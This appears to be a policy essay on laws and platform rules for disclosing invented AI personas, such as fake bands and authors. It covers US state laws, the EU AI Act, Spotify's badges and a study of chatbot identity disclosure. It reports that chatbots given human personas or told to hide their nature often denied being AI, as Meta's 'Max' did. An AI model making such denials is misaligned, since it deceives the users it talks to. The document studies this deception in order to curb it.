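Legislators in at least eight other states proposed similar rules. Michigan's *Senate Bill No. 82* (1991) covered any live show in which part of the singing or playing came from a recording. Under the bill, the promoter had to warn the venue and every ticket agent in writing. The venue then had to print "Portions of this musical performance are pre-recorded" on each ticket and in each printed advertisement, and make the same point on radio and television. Ticket agents had to display the notice beside their windows and tell telephone buyers before a sale. A promoter who gave no warning would have committed a felony and faced a fine of up to $50,000, while venues and agents risked fines of up to $5,000.

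The Michigan bill was too broad to be much use. It would have required the same notice for one taped violin part as for a show in which nobody sang live, and fans who saw the notice on many of their tickets would soon have stopped reading it.

Of these bills, New Hampshire's is the only one Jezebel could find that became law. The New Hampshire General Court's *Disclosure of Information Relating to Musical Performances* (1992), in force since January 1993, covers far fewer shows. It applies only if the promoter knows, before tickets go on sale, that all the lead vocals will be recorded, so a concert with even one song sung live is exempt. When the law applies, tickets must carry the performer's name and the words "vocals pre-recorded", and radio advertisements must explain that the lead vocals "will not actually be sung by" that performer. A violation is a misdemeanour, with fines that Jezebel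 reports as $1,000 for a person and $20,000 for a company.

The New Hampshire General Court still listed the law on its website in August 2026, but Jezebel found no sign that anyone had ever enforced it. The promoters' association, venues and promoter that replied to Jezebel either had not heard of it or said it had never affected them.

Even a promoter who obeyed the law would not have told Milli Vanilli's fans the most important fact, that other people had sung the vocals. The notice "Milli Vanilli vocals pre-recorded" implies that Rob Pilatus and Fab Morvan had sung them earlier. It would have corrected the belief that the singing was live, but not the belief that the two men were the singers. A "made with AI" label on a song by an invented singer could fail in much the same way, since fans might conclude that a real singer had used some software.

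In *Legislating Canned Performances*, a student note in a Californian law journal, Boessenecker (1992) reviewed popular music practices and existing law and concluded that disclosure laws for concerts were unnecessary and would be ineffective. New Hampshire's experience supports the claim that they would be ineffective, but it is more doubtful that they were unnecessary. Buyers of Milli Vanilli records did get refunds without a special statute, but the Philadelphia buyers could not sue as a class because fraud depends on what each buyer relied on. Under a disclosure law, a prosecutor needs to prove only that the notice was missing, and this advantage would matter just as much with AI songs.

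### Laws against borrowed band names

Truth in Music Advertising laws, which stop performers from giving concerts under the name of a famous group they have no connection to, spread much further. *New Jersey Truth in Music Advertising Law* (Soocher, 2009) reports that more than 26 states had passed one since 2004. Flagpole reports that more than 30 had done so before Hawaii joined them in 2020, and that there is no federal equivalent.

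New Jersey's version distinguishes the "recording group", which made the records, from the "performing group", which wants to use the name on stage. Justia's *Conditions for advertising or conducting a live musical performance* (2023) lists the main ways to qualify: the performers own the federal registration of the group's name, or at least one of them belonged to the recording group and has a legal right to the name. A federal court ruled in April 2009 that the law also applies to unregistered names that a group has acquired through use.

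These laws probably succeeded where the lip-sync bills failed because well-known victims with something to lose supported them. Mary Wilson of The Supremes campaigned for them, and a trade association persuaded legislators in one state after another. It is also easy to check who was in a group. The only people behind the lip-sync bills were annoyed concertgoers, many of whom kept buying tickets.

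These laws do little against AI personas. They might stop someone from staging a hologram show as The Supremes without permission, but they would not have helped Lathe of Heaven, the punk band whose Spotify page carried someone else's AI song, because no one was giving a concert. When a band is invented, no real group has had its name taken, so there is no wronged group to complain.

### California's bot law

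California was the first state to pass a general law about bots that pose as people. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) has been in force since July 2019. Its definition is narrow, and a prosecutor must prove every one of its many conditions.

A "bot" is an automated online account for which "all or substantially all" of the posts or actions are not the result of a person. An account run by a person is not a bot, even if software drafts the words. Tim Boucher used ChatGPT for his denials as The Velvet Sundown but posted them himself, so his account was almost certainly not a bot. The word "person" includes companies, so a company might argue that everything its software posts is the result of a person, namely itself. A court would probably reject that argument, because accepting it would make most of the law meaningless.

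The user of the bot must also intend to mislead someone in California about the bot's artificial identity. They must do so to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote in an election. Suppose a bot called Jenny pretends to be a human shop assistant and accurately describes a kettle. Jenny's owner has misled the customer about who is talking, but arguably not about the content, and so may not have broken the law. The law also doesn't cover a bot that pretends to be a lonely widow but doesn't try to sell anything or influence a vote.

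Anyone who discloses that the account is a bot escapes liability, provided the disclosure is clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot talks to. The law imposes no duty on the companies that provide online platforms.

The bill contains no penalty of its own. The law firm Perkins Coie explains that officials enforce it through California's unfair competition law, with fines of up to $2,500 per violation. Schwartz (2019) pointed out that private individuals cannot sue under it and that the state expected to spend little on enforcement.

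In 2025 Assemblymember Lori Wilson tried to turn this narrow ban on deception into a general duty to disclose. Under her bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025), anyone who let a bot communicate autonomously would have had to ensure that it identified itself in its first message, answered truthfully if asked, and did not otherwise try to mislead people about what it was. The first-message requirement resembles Toby Walsh's red flag rule. The bill would also have removed the conditions about sales and votes, repealed the exemption for platforms and set a penalty of $1,000 per violation. It covered only bots that a reasonable person could take for a human, which excluded cartoon characters in video games.

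The committee's analysis includes an example of why the duty to answer truthfully matters. Wired reporters asked "Max", a Meta chatbot modelled on a celebrity chef, whether it was an AI. It replied, "No AI here", although the words "AI by Meta" appeared under its picture. Under the existing law, the label might protect Meta even if Max were selling something, but under Wilson's bill the answer would have been a violation regardless of the label.

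Microsoft supported the bill, and the Assembly passed it by 77 votes to 2. A Senate committee held it without a vote on 29 August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). In May 2026, Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* still showed the main section of the 2018 law unchanged, so California still has no general rule that bots must be disclosed as bots.

### Newer laws on chatbots

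Instead, the state has passed laws on particular kinds of chatbot. Its companion chatbot law, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires operators to disclose that the companion is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think it human. National Law Review's *When AI Feels Human* (2026) stresses that this law, unlike the bot law, lets private individuals sue.

A law on customer service followed in September 2026. According to CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), it bans businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue from presenting a customer service chatbot as human, and requires disclosure where a reasonable person would be misled. These businesses must also try to connect a customer to a person within 15 minutes, or book an appointment. Penalties are up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

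New Jersey also has a law against deceptive sales bots, much like California's, according to Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes 2025 as the first year in which several states introduced or passed bills aimed specifically at chatbots, and lists Utah, New York, California and Maine. All of these laws concern software that talks to people, and none concerns a song or a book.

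### New York's synthetic performers

New York took a different approach with a law on advertisements that feature people who don't exist. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it took effect on 9 June 2026.

A "synthetic performer" is a digital creation, made with generative AI or another software algorithm, that is meant to look like a human performer in a visual or audiovisual performance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026) explains that the definition covers only figures that nobody could recognise as an identifiable real person. The law therefore applies to an invented woman in a shampoo advertisement, while other laws deal with generated copies of film stars.

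Under New York's law, anyone in the business of selling goods or services who produces an advertisement with a synthetic performer must conspicuously disclose it. This applies only if the advertiser actually knows that the performer is synthetic, so a shop that buys a finished film from an agency without asking may not be liable. The penalty is $1,000 for the first violation and $5,000 for each later one. McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law* notes that the law gives private people no express right to sue, which probably leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general.

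Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) emphasises that the duty to disclose arises from the synthetic performer's presence, whether or not the advertisement is false or misleading. An advertiser therefore can't argue, as Arista did about Milli Vanilli's records, that customers were buying for other reasons. This makes New York's law much easier to apply than California's, which depends on several linked intentions.

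For music and books, the law's exemptions matter more than its rule. The law doesn't apply to audio advertisements, or where AI only translates a human performer's words. It also exempts advertisements for "expressive works" such as films, television programmes, streaming content and video games. News12 New York (2026) reports that this exemption is for works that feature the synthetic performer, so a trailer can show a synthetic character from the film without a disclosure. This makes sense for a film, whose viewers expect invented characters. A band's album is also an expressive work, but its listeners may believe that the people in the advertisement made it. Neumann (2026), in *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law*, warns that several of the law's provisions are open to interpretation, and this exemption may well be one of them.

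### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union has the broadest rules. Article 50 of its AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The rules can also cover AI makers outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output. The Act sets separate duties for "providers", who develop an AI system or put one into service under their own name, and "deployers", who use one for more than private purposes.

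Providers of systems that talk directly to people must design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI. This duty applies whether or not sales, votes or an intent to deceive are involved. The only exceptions are where the fact is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, or where the law permits the system for purposes such as detecting crime. People must be told clearly, no later than the first interaction.

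Providers of systems that generate sound, images, video or text must also mark the output so that software can detect its origin. The marks must be as effective and robust as technically feasible. Systems that only help with standard editing are exempt. For a generated song, the duty falls on the company that makes the generator, not the person who uploads the song, and listeners need not be able to see or hear the mark. California's AI Transparency Act similarly requires large developers to embed marks in images, video and sound, but not in text. EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* reports that the legislature delayed the act to the same date, 2 August 2026.

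Deployers must visibly disclose deep fakes. They must also disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. Both duties have exceptions directly relevant to AI personas.

The Act defines a deep fake as AI-made or AI-altered image, sound or video that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. A generated recording of the Pope plainly fits, but it is much less clear whether a photograph of a man who has never existed does. On a strict reading, the portrait of The Velvet Sundown's Gabe Farrow isn't a deep fake, however real it looks, because he resembles no existing person. On a looser reading, it is one, because a photorealistic face resembles existing persons in general, just as a generated photograph of a car crash resembles real crashes, and the rule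 is meant to stop people from taking such images for evidence.

The strict reading fits the words better, since "existing" would otherwise add very little. But under that reading, a fake photograph of a real singer needs a label and a fake photograph of a fake singer doesn't, which is odd because the fake singer's fans know even less. The setting can also change whether a picture needs a label. A picture of Farrow on the stage of a real concert hall in Amsterdam resembles an existing place and would falsely appear to record a concert there. The European Commission issued its final guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July 2026, 13 days before the duties began, but they don't bind judges, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of "existing persons" for good.

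If a deep fake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the deployer must still disclose it, but only in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment. A line in a video's credits might be enough. This exception leaves room for most satire. It applies only if the work is "evidently" creative, so a music video qualifies, but a band photograph that looks like journalism may not.

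The exception for text removes the duty to label altogether if a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and a human has reviewed it or exercised editorial control over it. The reasoning is that a responsible editor protects readers better than a label does. That is reasonable for a newspaper that uses AI to draft a report on the budget and has a journalist check it. It works badly for the invented freelance journalist Margaux Blanchard. If AI did write her article on the dangers facing reporters in Guatemala, it was a text about a matter of public interest, but a magazine's editors accepted it and took responsibility for publishing it. The magazine could therefore argue that the article needed no label, even though she had fooled its editors too.

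### One invented band under every law

Suppose that Martin, who lives in Dublin, creates a band called Low Pavement. He makes its songs, including the singer's voice, with a song generator. He generates photorealistic pictures of four members and writes a biography in which they met at school in Cork. He also sets up an account in the singer's name that answers fans automatically, and he rarely reads its replies. Martin sells T-shirts to the band's listeners in New York, California and France.

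The songs need no visible label in any of these places unless the singer's voice imitates a real person's. New York's law exempts audio advertisements and doesn't cover songs. California's bot law applies to accounts. In the EU, the company behind the song generator must put a machine-readable mark in the recording. A streaming service could detect the mark and show it to listeners, but Article 50 doesn't require it to. If Martin had copied a living star's voice, the recording would probably be a deep fake, and he would have to disclose that in some unobtrusive way.

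Disclosure laws are more likely to apply to pictures of the band. In New York, a video advertisement for the T-shirts showing the four men playing guitar must carry a notice. An advertisement for the album may be exempt because the album is an expressive work, although the men appear on it only as voices. Martin's argument for the exemption would be stronger if he also made a music video with the same four men. In the EU, the disclosure requirement depends on whether an invented face can count as a deep fake, or on whether Martin has put his band in front of something real.

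Martin's clearest duties concern the fan account. Article 50 requires that it be clear to fans from the first exchange that they are talking to an AI. This duty probably falls on Martin as the system's provider, since he put it into service under his own or the band's name. He breaks California's bot law if the account tells a fan, "I wrote this one for my dad, and the vinyl is out on Friday," because the message conceals that the sender is an AI, makes a false claim about the song and tries to sell something. If the account only chats about the weather, the bot law doesn't apply. A prosecutor could argue that all such chat promotes the band, but a fan who plays a song on a free streaming account may not have bought anything. If the account holds long private conversations with lonely fans, California's law on companion chatbots might cover it, and that law lets private individuals sue.

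None of these laws requires Martin to correct the biography, because it isn't a bot, a synthetic performer or a deep fake. Yet it deceives fans more thoroughly than anything else he has made, and those who read about four school friends from Cork may believe every word. The only remedy is older law about misleading trade. In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive commercial practices. Arnall Golden Gregory's *A ‘Psy Op’ in Indie Rock*, which discusses marketing agencies that run networks of fake fans, explains that leaving out a fact can also be deceptive, particularly if the fact would affect what consumers do. The publisher Elizabeth Ann West's remark that AI novels sell fine if one hides the AI would be useful evidence that knowing about the AI affects what people buy.

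### One invented novelist

Martin then publishes a novel under the name Hannah Pike, who according to the jacket spent 30 years as a midwife in Galway. A chatbot wrote the text, Martin tidied it, and an image generator produced Pike's portrait.

The novel itself needs no visible label. In the EU, the company that makes the chatbot must put machine-readable marks in its text as far as feasible, but such marks are hard to preserve when somebody retypes or rewrites the text. Article 50's duty to disclose AI text doesn't apply, because a love story set in a maternity ward isn't published to inform the public on a matter of public interest. Martin would be exempt anyway, because he reviewed the text and is responsible for publishing it.

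Hannah's portrait probably needs no label in New York either, because the state's definition requires the impression of a performance, which a portrait on a book jacket hardly gives. A generated film of her reading the first chapter would be more likely to need one, though Martin could again claim the exemption for expressive works. In the EU, the portrait raises the same question about "existing persons" as the band's pictures. Only general consumer law applies to the jacket biography, as with the band's. If Martin lets software answer readers' letters to Hannah, the rules for the band's fan account apply here too.

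If Hannah's false memoir described neglect in a real hospital and readers wrote to their politicians about it, the book would be informing the public on a matter of public interest. Martin could still avoid a label because he had edited the book and taken responsibility for it. Article 50 doesn't address his real offence, which is inventing a witness.

| Part of the persona | What somebody must disclose | Who must do it | What goes unregulated by these laws |
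|---|---|---|---|
| Songs with an invented AI voice | A machine-readable mark (EU) | The company behind the song generator | Any notice that a listener can hear or see |
| Pictures and videos of the band | A conspicuous notice in advertisements for goods such as T-shirts (New York); a visible label if an invented person counts as a deep fake (EU) | The advertiser; the person who publishes the pictures | Pictures on a streaming page, and probably many advertisements for the music (New York) |
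| Account that answers fans | That it is an AI, by first contact (EU); that it is a bot, if it deceives people to make sales or win votes (California) | The provider of the system; the user of the bot | Chat that sells nothing, under California's bot law |
| Band's or author's life story | Nothing | Nobody | All of it, apart from general consumer law |
| Text of a novel | A machine-readable mark, where feasible (EU) | The company behind the chatbot | Any notice that a reader can see |
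| AI text on matters of public interest | That AI generated it, unless a human reviews it and someone takes editorial responsibility (EU) | The publisher | Invented witnesses whose stories an editor has approved |
| Author's portrait | A visible label if an invented person counts as a deep fake (EU) | The person who publishes it | An ordinary jacket photograph in New York |

### Should the laws go further?

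New York requires a notice about the invented woman in the shampoo advertisement, whom viewers soon forget, but not about an invented singer whose life story has won him devoted fans. Supporters of a wider law can argue that concealment most harms the people who care most about a creator, and that present laws protect those people least. A general duty to disclose would also help honest musicians and authors, whose rivals now undersell or outsell them by lying about who made the work.

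The main objection to disclosure laws in the United States is based on the First Amendment, which protects speech and also limits the government's power to compel it. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected to Wilson's bill on this ground. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025), the EFF argued that requiring disclosure from all bots, not just deceptive ones, served no significant interest. It added that chatbots can be a vehicle for human speech. People write the answers in simple question-and-answer programs and the code of more advanced ones.

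The committee replied that constitutional rights belong to people. It quoted the law professor Cass Sunstein's remark that "a toaster does not have First Amendment rights", though Sunstein accepts that restrictions on AI can violate the rights of the humans behind it. In a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that First Amendment protection might weaken as software makes more of the choices itself. The committee also argued that courts usually uphold disclosure rules, citing a 2018 appeal court ruling upholding New York's requirement that charities report their donors to the state. That was a poor choice, because the Supreme Court struck down a very similar Californian rule in 2021.

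Barrett's distinction is more useful. Martin doesn't read what the fan account says, so requiring it to identify itself hardly interferes with anything he wants to express. But he chose his songs, rejected others and perhaps rewrote the words, and the committee itself cites scholars who think that AI output someone has carefully shaped may convey that person's ideas. A law that made him print a statement on every album or novel would therefore face a harder challenge than a law about his bot.

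His lies about the band are partly protected too. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to falsely claim a military medal, holding that a statement does not lose protection merely because it is false. Congress responded with a narrower law against people who tell the lie to get money or another tangible benefit. A similarly narrow law would suit invented authors. It would ban using a made-up life story to sell a work as a human being's, but it would leave alone the novelist who tells harmless tales at parties. Martin could keep writing about Cork as long as he admitted that it was fiction. Legislators would also not have to decide how much AI help requires a label, which no legislature has done well.

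Bot disclosure laws threaten anonymous speech less than they seem to, provided they are written carefully. In 1995 the Supreme Court upheld an Ohio woman's right to hand out unsigned leaflets against a school tax, but a law can require people to disclose that they use a bot without making them give their names. The danger lies in enforcement. Officials have to find out who runs an account before they can prosecute, and a dissident whose enemies report her as a bot may have to reveal her identity to clear herself. Legislators could reduce this danger by requiring a court order to unmask an account and by leaving the burden of proof with the prosecutor.

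The most damaging objection to disclosure laws is that they are hard to enforce. Nobody has publicly identified the creator of The Velvet Sundown, so it's unclear whom an attorney general would have sued. Advertisers are easier to find because they have a product to sell and an address. Small makers risk little even if they are caught. The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaches of Article 50, but for small businesses the limit is the lower of the two. If Low Pavement brought in €6,000 and Martin had no other income, his largest fine would be €180.

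A fine of 3 per cent would do almost nothing to deter him. In the earlier example of a creator deciding whether to hide the use of AI, disclosure brings in 70 for certain, while hiding brings in 100 − β(65 + F) on average, where β is the probability of being caught and F is the fine. With a 3 per cent fine, hiding pays as long as β is below about 44 per cent, compared with 46 per cent with no fine. If only one maker in a hundred gets caught, F has to exceed 2,935 to deter hiding, or about 29 times what the work would have earned. Even if a label reduced the work's value by only 6 per cent and exposure halved what was left, the fine would have to be more than five times the work's value at that rate of detection.

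Few courts would impose fines of that size for a misleading band biography, and such fines would be cruel to someone who had broken the rule by mistake. Raising the chance of detection is a more realistic way to make a law work. California and New York could let buyers or rival musicians sue, as California already does for companion chatbots, though that would invite weak claims against authors whose prose only sounds artificial. Legislators could also put the duty to disclose on businesses that are easier to find. A streaming service may not know who Martin is, but it needs an account to send the royalties to. The 2018 bot law expressly exempted online platforms from any obligation.

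## Rules for AI personas on platforms and in conversation

Streaming services and AI companies can set their own rules, which can reach people an attorney general can't find. For example, the unknown maker of The Velvet Sundown still had to upload the songs somewhere. In August 2025, a few weeks after that affair, Michigan Public's *AI-generated music is here to stay* (2025) reported that Spotify was taking no steps to label AI-generated content, unlike YouTube, Meta and TikTok. Spotify changed its policy the following year.

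### Spotify's AI Persona badge

On 11 August 2026 Spotify announced a badge for "AI Personas", which its help page for musicians defines as artists whose public identity is a realistic-looking person made with AI. The public identity is what the profile presents, mainly the name and the pictures, including album covers that show the artist. The definition excludes characters who don't look photorealistic and real people who use stage names, according to Hypebot's *Spotify AI Persona Badge* (2026), a guest post from the Anarxhy blog.

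A Spotify profile can get the badge in two ways. The maker can switch it on in Spotify for Artists, the tool musicians use to manage their profiles, and listeners who tap the badge then see the words "AI Persona". Otherwise, Spotify's staff may review the profile and add "Likely AI Persona". They start with artists whose audiences exceed a certain size, which Spotify says will cover the vast majority of profiles that people visit. Spotify notifies the artist, who can confirm the badge or appeal. If the artist does nothing, the badge stays. Spotify makes the final decision and may review a profile again if its name, picture or biography changes.

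Spotify's badge describes the artist, not the music. *AI Persona Badging*, its help page for listeners, says that an artist with the badge may release music made entirely by humans. Musicians can separately describe their use of AI in a song through voluntary "AI credits". Spotify says it judges identities because musicians use AI in many different ways, whereas it is clear whether a profile represents an actual human. The Next Web's *Spotify will badge AI artist profiles* says this is much easier to enforce than tracing the origin of every track. That is probably right, since a reviewer can look for concerts and old photographs instead of relying on software to analyze a recording. But the badge would not have exposed Milli Vanilli, because Pilatus and Morvan were real people.

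Listeners began to see Spotify's AI persona badges in mid-September. By 20 October Spotify had labelled thousands of profiles, according to Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026). That count doesn't show how many personas the reviewers missed or how many real people they labelled by mistake. Hypebot's guide warned in November that some listeners might not see the badges yet.

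Spotify also said in its October statement that it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks and kept over 50 million out of recommendations. These figures are weak evidence about the badge, because spam includes duplicates and mass uploads with no invented singer behind them. The 75 million figure may also be old, since The Next Web gives the same total for the twelve months to September 2025. Spotify admitted in the statement that AI detection has limits and will get harder as the technology improves.

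### Keeping personas out of recommendations

Spotify leaves labelled personas out of the playlists that its editors and software compile, unless a listener has shown an interest, for example by following the artist. PPC Land's *Spotify drops AI Persona artists from recommendations in mid September* says that listeners now have to find a persona before Spotify can recommend it. Being left out affects a persona's income more than the label does, because many artists get most of their plays from recommendations.

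Geudens (2026), in *Music platforms are betting on human slop*, accepts labelling AI-generated music but objects to excluding it. Spotify says that listeners dislike finding out that an apparently human artist is AI-generated. Geudens answers that a label solves this problem, and that Spotify already has ways to deal with bad music. It can stop recommending a song that everybody skips after seven seconds, and it can refuse to pay for faked plays. He also cites a survey of 9,000 people for Deezer, in which 97 per cent failed to tell fully AI-generated music from human music in a blind test.

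Geudens is right that the listeners' complaint supports only a label, but a badge on The Velvet Sundown's profile wouldn't have reached people who heard the band in Discover Weekly and never looked at the screen. The exclusion ensures that Spotify doesn't play an invented singer to people who haven't chosen one. A setting that let listeners decide would do this too, and would suit the survey's other findings better. Eighty per cent of respondents wanted AI music labelled and 73 per cent wanted to know when a platform was recommending it, but neither answer is a request to remove it.

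Spotify's other reason for the exclusion is that its programming favours "authentic artists building careers in music", a choice a radio station can also make. The exclusion protects human musicians from open competition with AI personas as well as from deception, so people who object only to concealment have no reason to support it. It covers only the recommendations of Spotify's own editors and software, but The Velvet Sundown also spread through other people's playlists.

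The exclusion also gives makers a reason to hide that a persona is AI. In the earlier example, an unlabelled work was worth 100, a labelled one 70 and an exposed one 35, so hiding paid when the chance of being caught was below about 46 per cent. Suppose that losing recommendations halves the income of declared and exposed personas, to 35 and 17.5. If β is the chance of being caught, a maker who hides gets 100 − 82.5β on average, which is more than 35 whenever β is below 65/82.5, or about 79 per cent.

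Even this may overstate the risk of hiding. If Spotify catches a maker, he can confirm the badge, and the profile then reads "AI Persona" instead of "Likely AI Persona". The Next Web notes that Spotify has described no penalty beyond the badge and the exclusion from recommendations. He therefore ends up in the same position as a maker who declared the persona on the first day, but has had months of recommendations. Someone who runs a hundred small personas may never reach the audience size at which reviews begin. Spotify could give makers more reason to declare their personas by offering declared ones something that caught ones don't get, such as a place in recommendations to listeners who have said they don't mind AI artists.

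### Labels for people, personas and recordings

Spotify had tried the opposite approach in April 2026 with "Verified by Spotify", a green tick for human artists. According to CBS News' *Spotify's new badge identifies human artists, as AI music floods in*, staff look for signs of a real artist on and off the platform, such as concert dates, merchandise and linked social media accounts. Profiles that appear to represent AI personas don't qualify. BGR's *Spotify's New Badge Will Finally Help You Tell Real Artists From AI* notes that Spotify described this exclusion as applying "at launch", which leaves room to admit them later.

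By August, Spotify had verified hundreds of thousands of profiles, which it said represented more than 99 per cent of the artists whom listeners actively search for. But invented singers are most likely to be among those whom listeners have never heard of and so don't search for. A missing verification tick doesn't distinguish a new human singer with no concerts or merchandise from a persona that the reviewers haven't found. Labelling personas as well helps, but if staff wrongly label the new singer as a likely AI persona, she loses recommendations early in her career, when she most needs them, and has to persuade Spotify that she is a real person.

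Other services label recordings. Deezer uses software to find fully AI-generated tracks, tags them and removes them from its recommendations and editorial playlists. In July 2026 it reported about 90,000 such tracks uploaded a day, more than half of all uploads. Apple Music is introducing labels for music in which AI played a material role, according to Absolute Label Services' *How Spotify & Apple Music Are Increasing AI Transparency*. The three approaches can produce different results for the same artist.

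| Artist | Spotify's persona badge | Deezer's tag | Apple Music's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented band with realistic portraits and generated songs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invented singer with a realistic portrait, whose songs human musicians wrote and recorded | Yes | No | No |
| Cartoon band with generated songs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Real person who releases generated songs under her own name and photograph | No | Yes | Yes |
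| Real singer who uses AI for part of a song | No | No | If the AI's part was material |

The last row includes famous people. Pickr's *Spotify adds AI labels on suspected artists* mentions that Paul McCartney and Randy Travis have both used AI in their music, and suggests that leaving them unlabelled may be unequal treatment. There isn't much inequality if the labels are meant to tell fans whether a singer exists. Fans who want to know how a song was made need the other kind of label, and The Velvet Sundown's listeners needed both.

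Neither Spotify's badge nor Deezer's tag covers a false biography. If the makers of The Velvet Sundown had used pencil drawings of Gabe Farrow and his friends, the band would apparently have escaped Spotify's badge, as it would the disclosure laws, even with the same biography. The songs would still have earned Deezer's tag, but listeners would have learned from it only that the songs were made with a generator, and would still have thought the four men were real.

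### What the UK's AI Security Institute proposes

A badge on a profile doesn't help someone who is talking to a persona by telephone or private message. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly by researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute, proposes letting an AI system play a role but requiring it to say clearly that it is an AI whenever a user directly asks.

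They compare this with on-screen notices and hidden marks in the output. Claude and Character.AI show a notice in small type, but a fraudster will leave it out and a telephone call has no screen. Software can look for hidden marks, but it can't yet detect them reliably while somebody is speaking. If the model itself answers truthfully, users can find out at any moment, in any app or call, whether they are talking to an AI. People who enjoy an immersive story can choose not to ask.

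The rule depends on a distinction between identity and role. "Are you a human?" is an identity question, because a system can't be both an AI and a human. "Are you my girlfriend?", "Are you a maths tutor?" and "Are you a woman?" are role questions. Gausen and colleagues think a system can answer these in character, since an AI can play those roles. When a user breaks from the story to check whether they are talking to a human, the system should break character, say that it is an AI and offer to continue.

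Under the same scheme, a system doesn't have to mention that it is an AI when someone asks about its childhood or how many cats it has. That is reasonable when the user knows she is talking to an AI. But fans of an invented singer are much more likely to ask about his childhood than about whether he is software, and each charming answer makes the second question seem less necessary. Gausen and colleagues present disclosure on request as a minimum and accept that it can't help people who never think to ask, such as parents who get a ransom call in a copy of their child's voice. Disclosure on request still makes fraud harder, because the caller must either risk being asked or work to stop the system from answering honestly.

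They also considered a standard code phrase that would make any AI system identify itself. The phrase would be easy to remember, but it would protect only people who had heard of it, and anyone who wanted a system to lie could train it to ignore the phrase.

### How often the models told the truth

Gausen and colleagues tested six models in text: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.3, DeepSeek's V3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, Alibaba's Qwen3 Next and EVI, a voice system from the company Hume. They asked each model, in 20 different wordings, whether it was an AI or a human. Before each question, they gave the model one of 35 sets of instructions like those a business gives a chatbot. Some made it a plain assistant, some gave it a human name and age, some also told it to stay in character, and some told it to hide that it was an AI. They repeated each combination ten times, for 7,000 answers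 per model. They also tested GPT-4o and EVI by voice, asking the questions in six synthetic voices.

Most of the models disclosed that they were AI almost every time when acting as plain assistants, though EVI did so much less often. Giving a model a simple human persona cut the disclosure rate to under 50 per cent for most models, and telling it to stay in character cut the rate further. When told to hide that they were AI, every model disclosed it in fewer than 1.5 per cent of answers. Even with an added general instruction to disclose when asked, the rate under these hostile instructions stayed below 25 per cent. GPT-4o disclosed more often in voice than in text, while the results for EVI were mixed.

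The researchers counted vague or evasive answers as failures along with claims to be human, so a rate under 50 per cent doesn't mean that the models lied more than half the time. This scoring is fair to a user who needs to know whether they are talking to an AI. GPT-4o graded the answers, including its own, but it disagreed with human graders on only two of the 200 answers they checked.

The drop with a simple persona is the most troubling result, because nobody had told those models to deceive anyone. A shop that names its chatbot Jane and gives her an age might unintentionally cause her to give false answers. Meta's celebrity-chef chatbot Max, which denied being an AI above a label identifying it as one, may have failed in this way.

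The results cover only single questions in English and models from before 2026, none of them from Anthropic or Google. Newer systems may do better, but four of the six models have open weights, so anyone who wants a persona that denies being an AI can download one of those four and keep running it for years.

Gausen and colleagues suggest training models to treat disclosure as a rule that businesses can't change, unlike tone or expertise. Developers could reward honest answers about identity, train models to resist instructions to suppress those answers, or add a filter that checks the output. Training can also make a model disclose too readily, for example by announcing that it is an AI in the middle of a bedtime story. The researchers argue that whoever deploys a model can't remove behaviour built into it, as they could an on-screen notice. That may be true when a company runs its own model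 and controls access to it, but people can retrain downloadable models, so those who deploy them also have to be held responsible.

### Seven candidate rules

Platforms, AI companies and the makers of personas could adopt seven rules:

1. An AI persona doesn't deny being an AI when someone sincerely asks.
2. Nobody offers a persona's invented life as evidence.
3. A persona doesn't claim to belong to a real community.
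4. A realistic portrait, film or voice of an invented person carries a label.
5. The people who worked on a persona's output get credit.
6. A named person or company answers for the persona.
7. Evident fiction and human pen names remain free.

The rule against denial protects people who have shown that the answer matters to them. Companies that sell interactive stories can object that it will spoil the fiction. For example, a user might set up a detective story about escaped androids in which her character asks every suspect whether he is human. Under the proposal by Gausen and colleagues, a direct question may be enough to make the system break character. A rule limited to sincere questions lets it continue, because she set up the game and knows she is talking to an AI. A business can't consent for her by telling its chatbot to deny being an AI. If the system can't tell whether a question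 is sincere, it should step out of the story, since a false answer may do much more harm than an unnecessary interruption of a few seconds.

A harder case is a lonely man who has talked to an AI companion for a year and asks, "You're real, aren't you?" None of the 20 wordings in the British test uses the word "real", and he may be asking whether the companion cares about him. But he may also have begun to believe he is talking to a person. A kind answer can address both possibilities, as long as it tells him he is talking to an AI.

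### Invented lives and real communities

The ban on invented evidence is meant to prevent the harm done by fake memoirs. It still lets personas invent lives, as singers and narrators often do. A persona can sing about a dead brother, just as a human songwriter can, because the listener doesn't need the brother to have existed. But the maker breaks the rule by saying in an interview that fans should trust the persona's advice on grief because the brother died.

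Suppose a hospital builds a chatbot called Ruth, labels it as an AI, and has it talk about "my chemotherapy" in words taken from interviews with real patients. Even though the label is clear and each sentence is true of someone, a frightened patient may take Ruth's story as one person's complete experience, when it combines one woman's mild nausea with another's quick recovery. The hospital can avoid this by having Ruth say what several patients reported. That sounds less intimate, which is a loss if the intimacy helped, but it lets patients judge how much weight to give each report.

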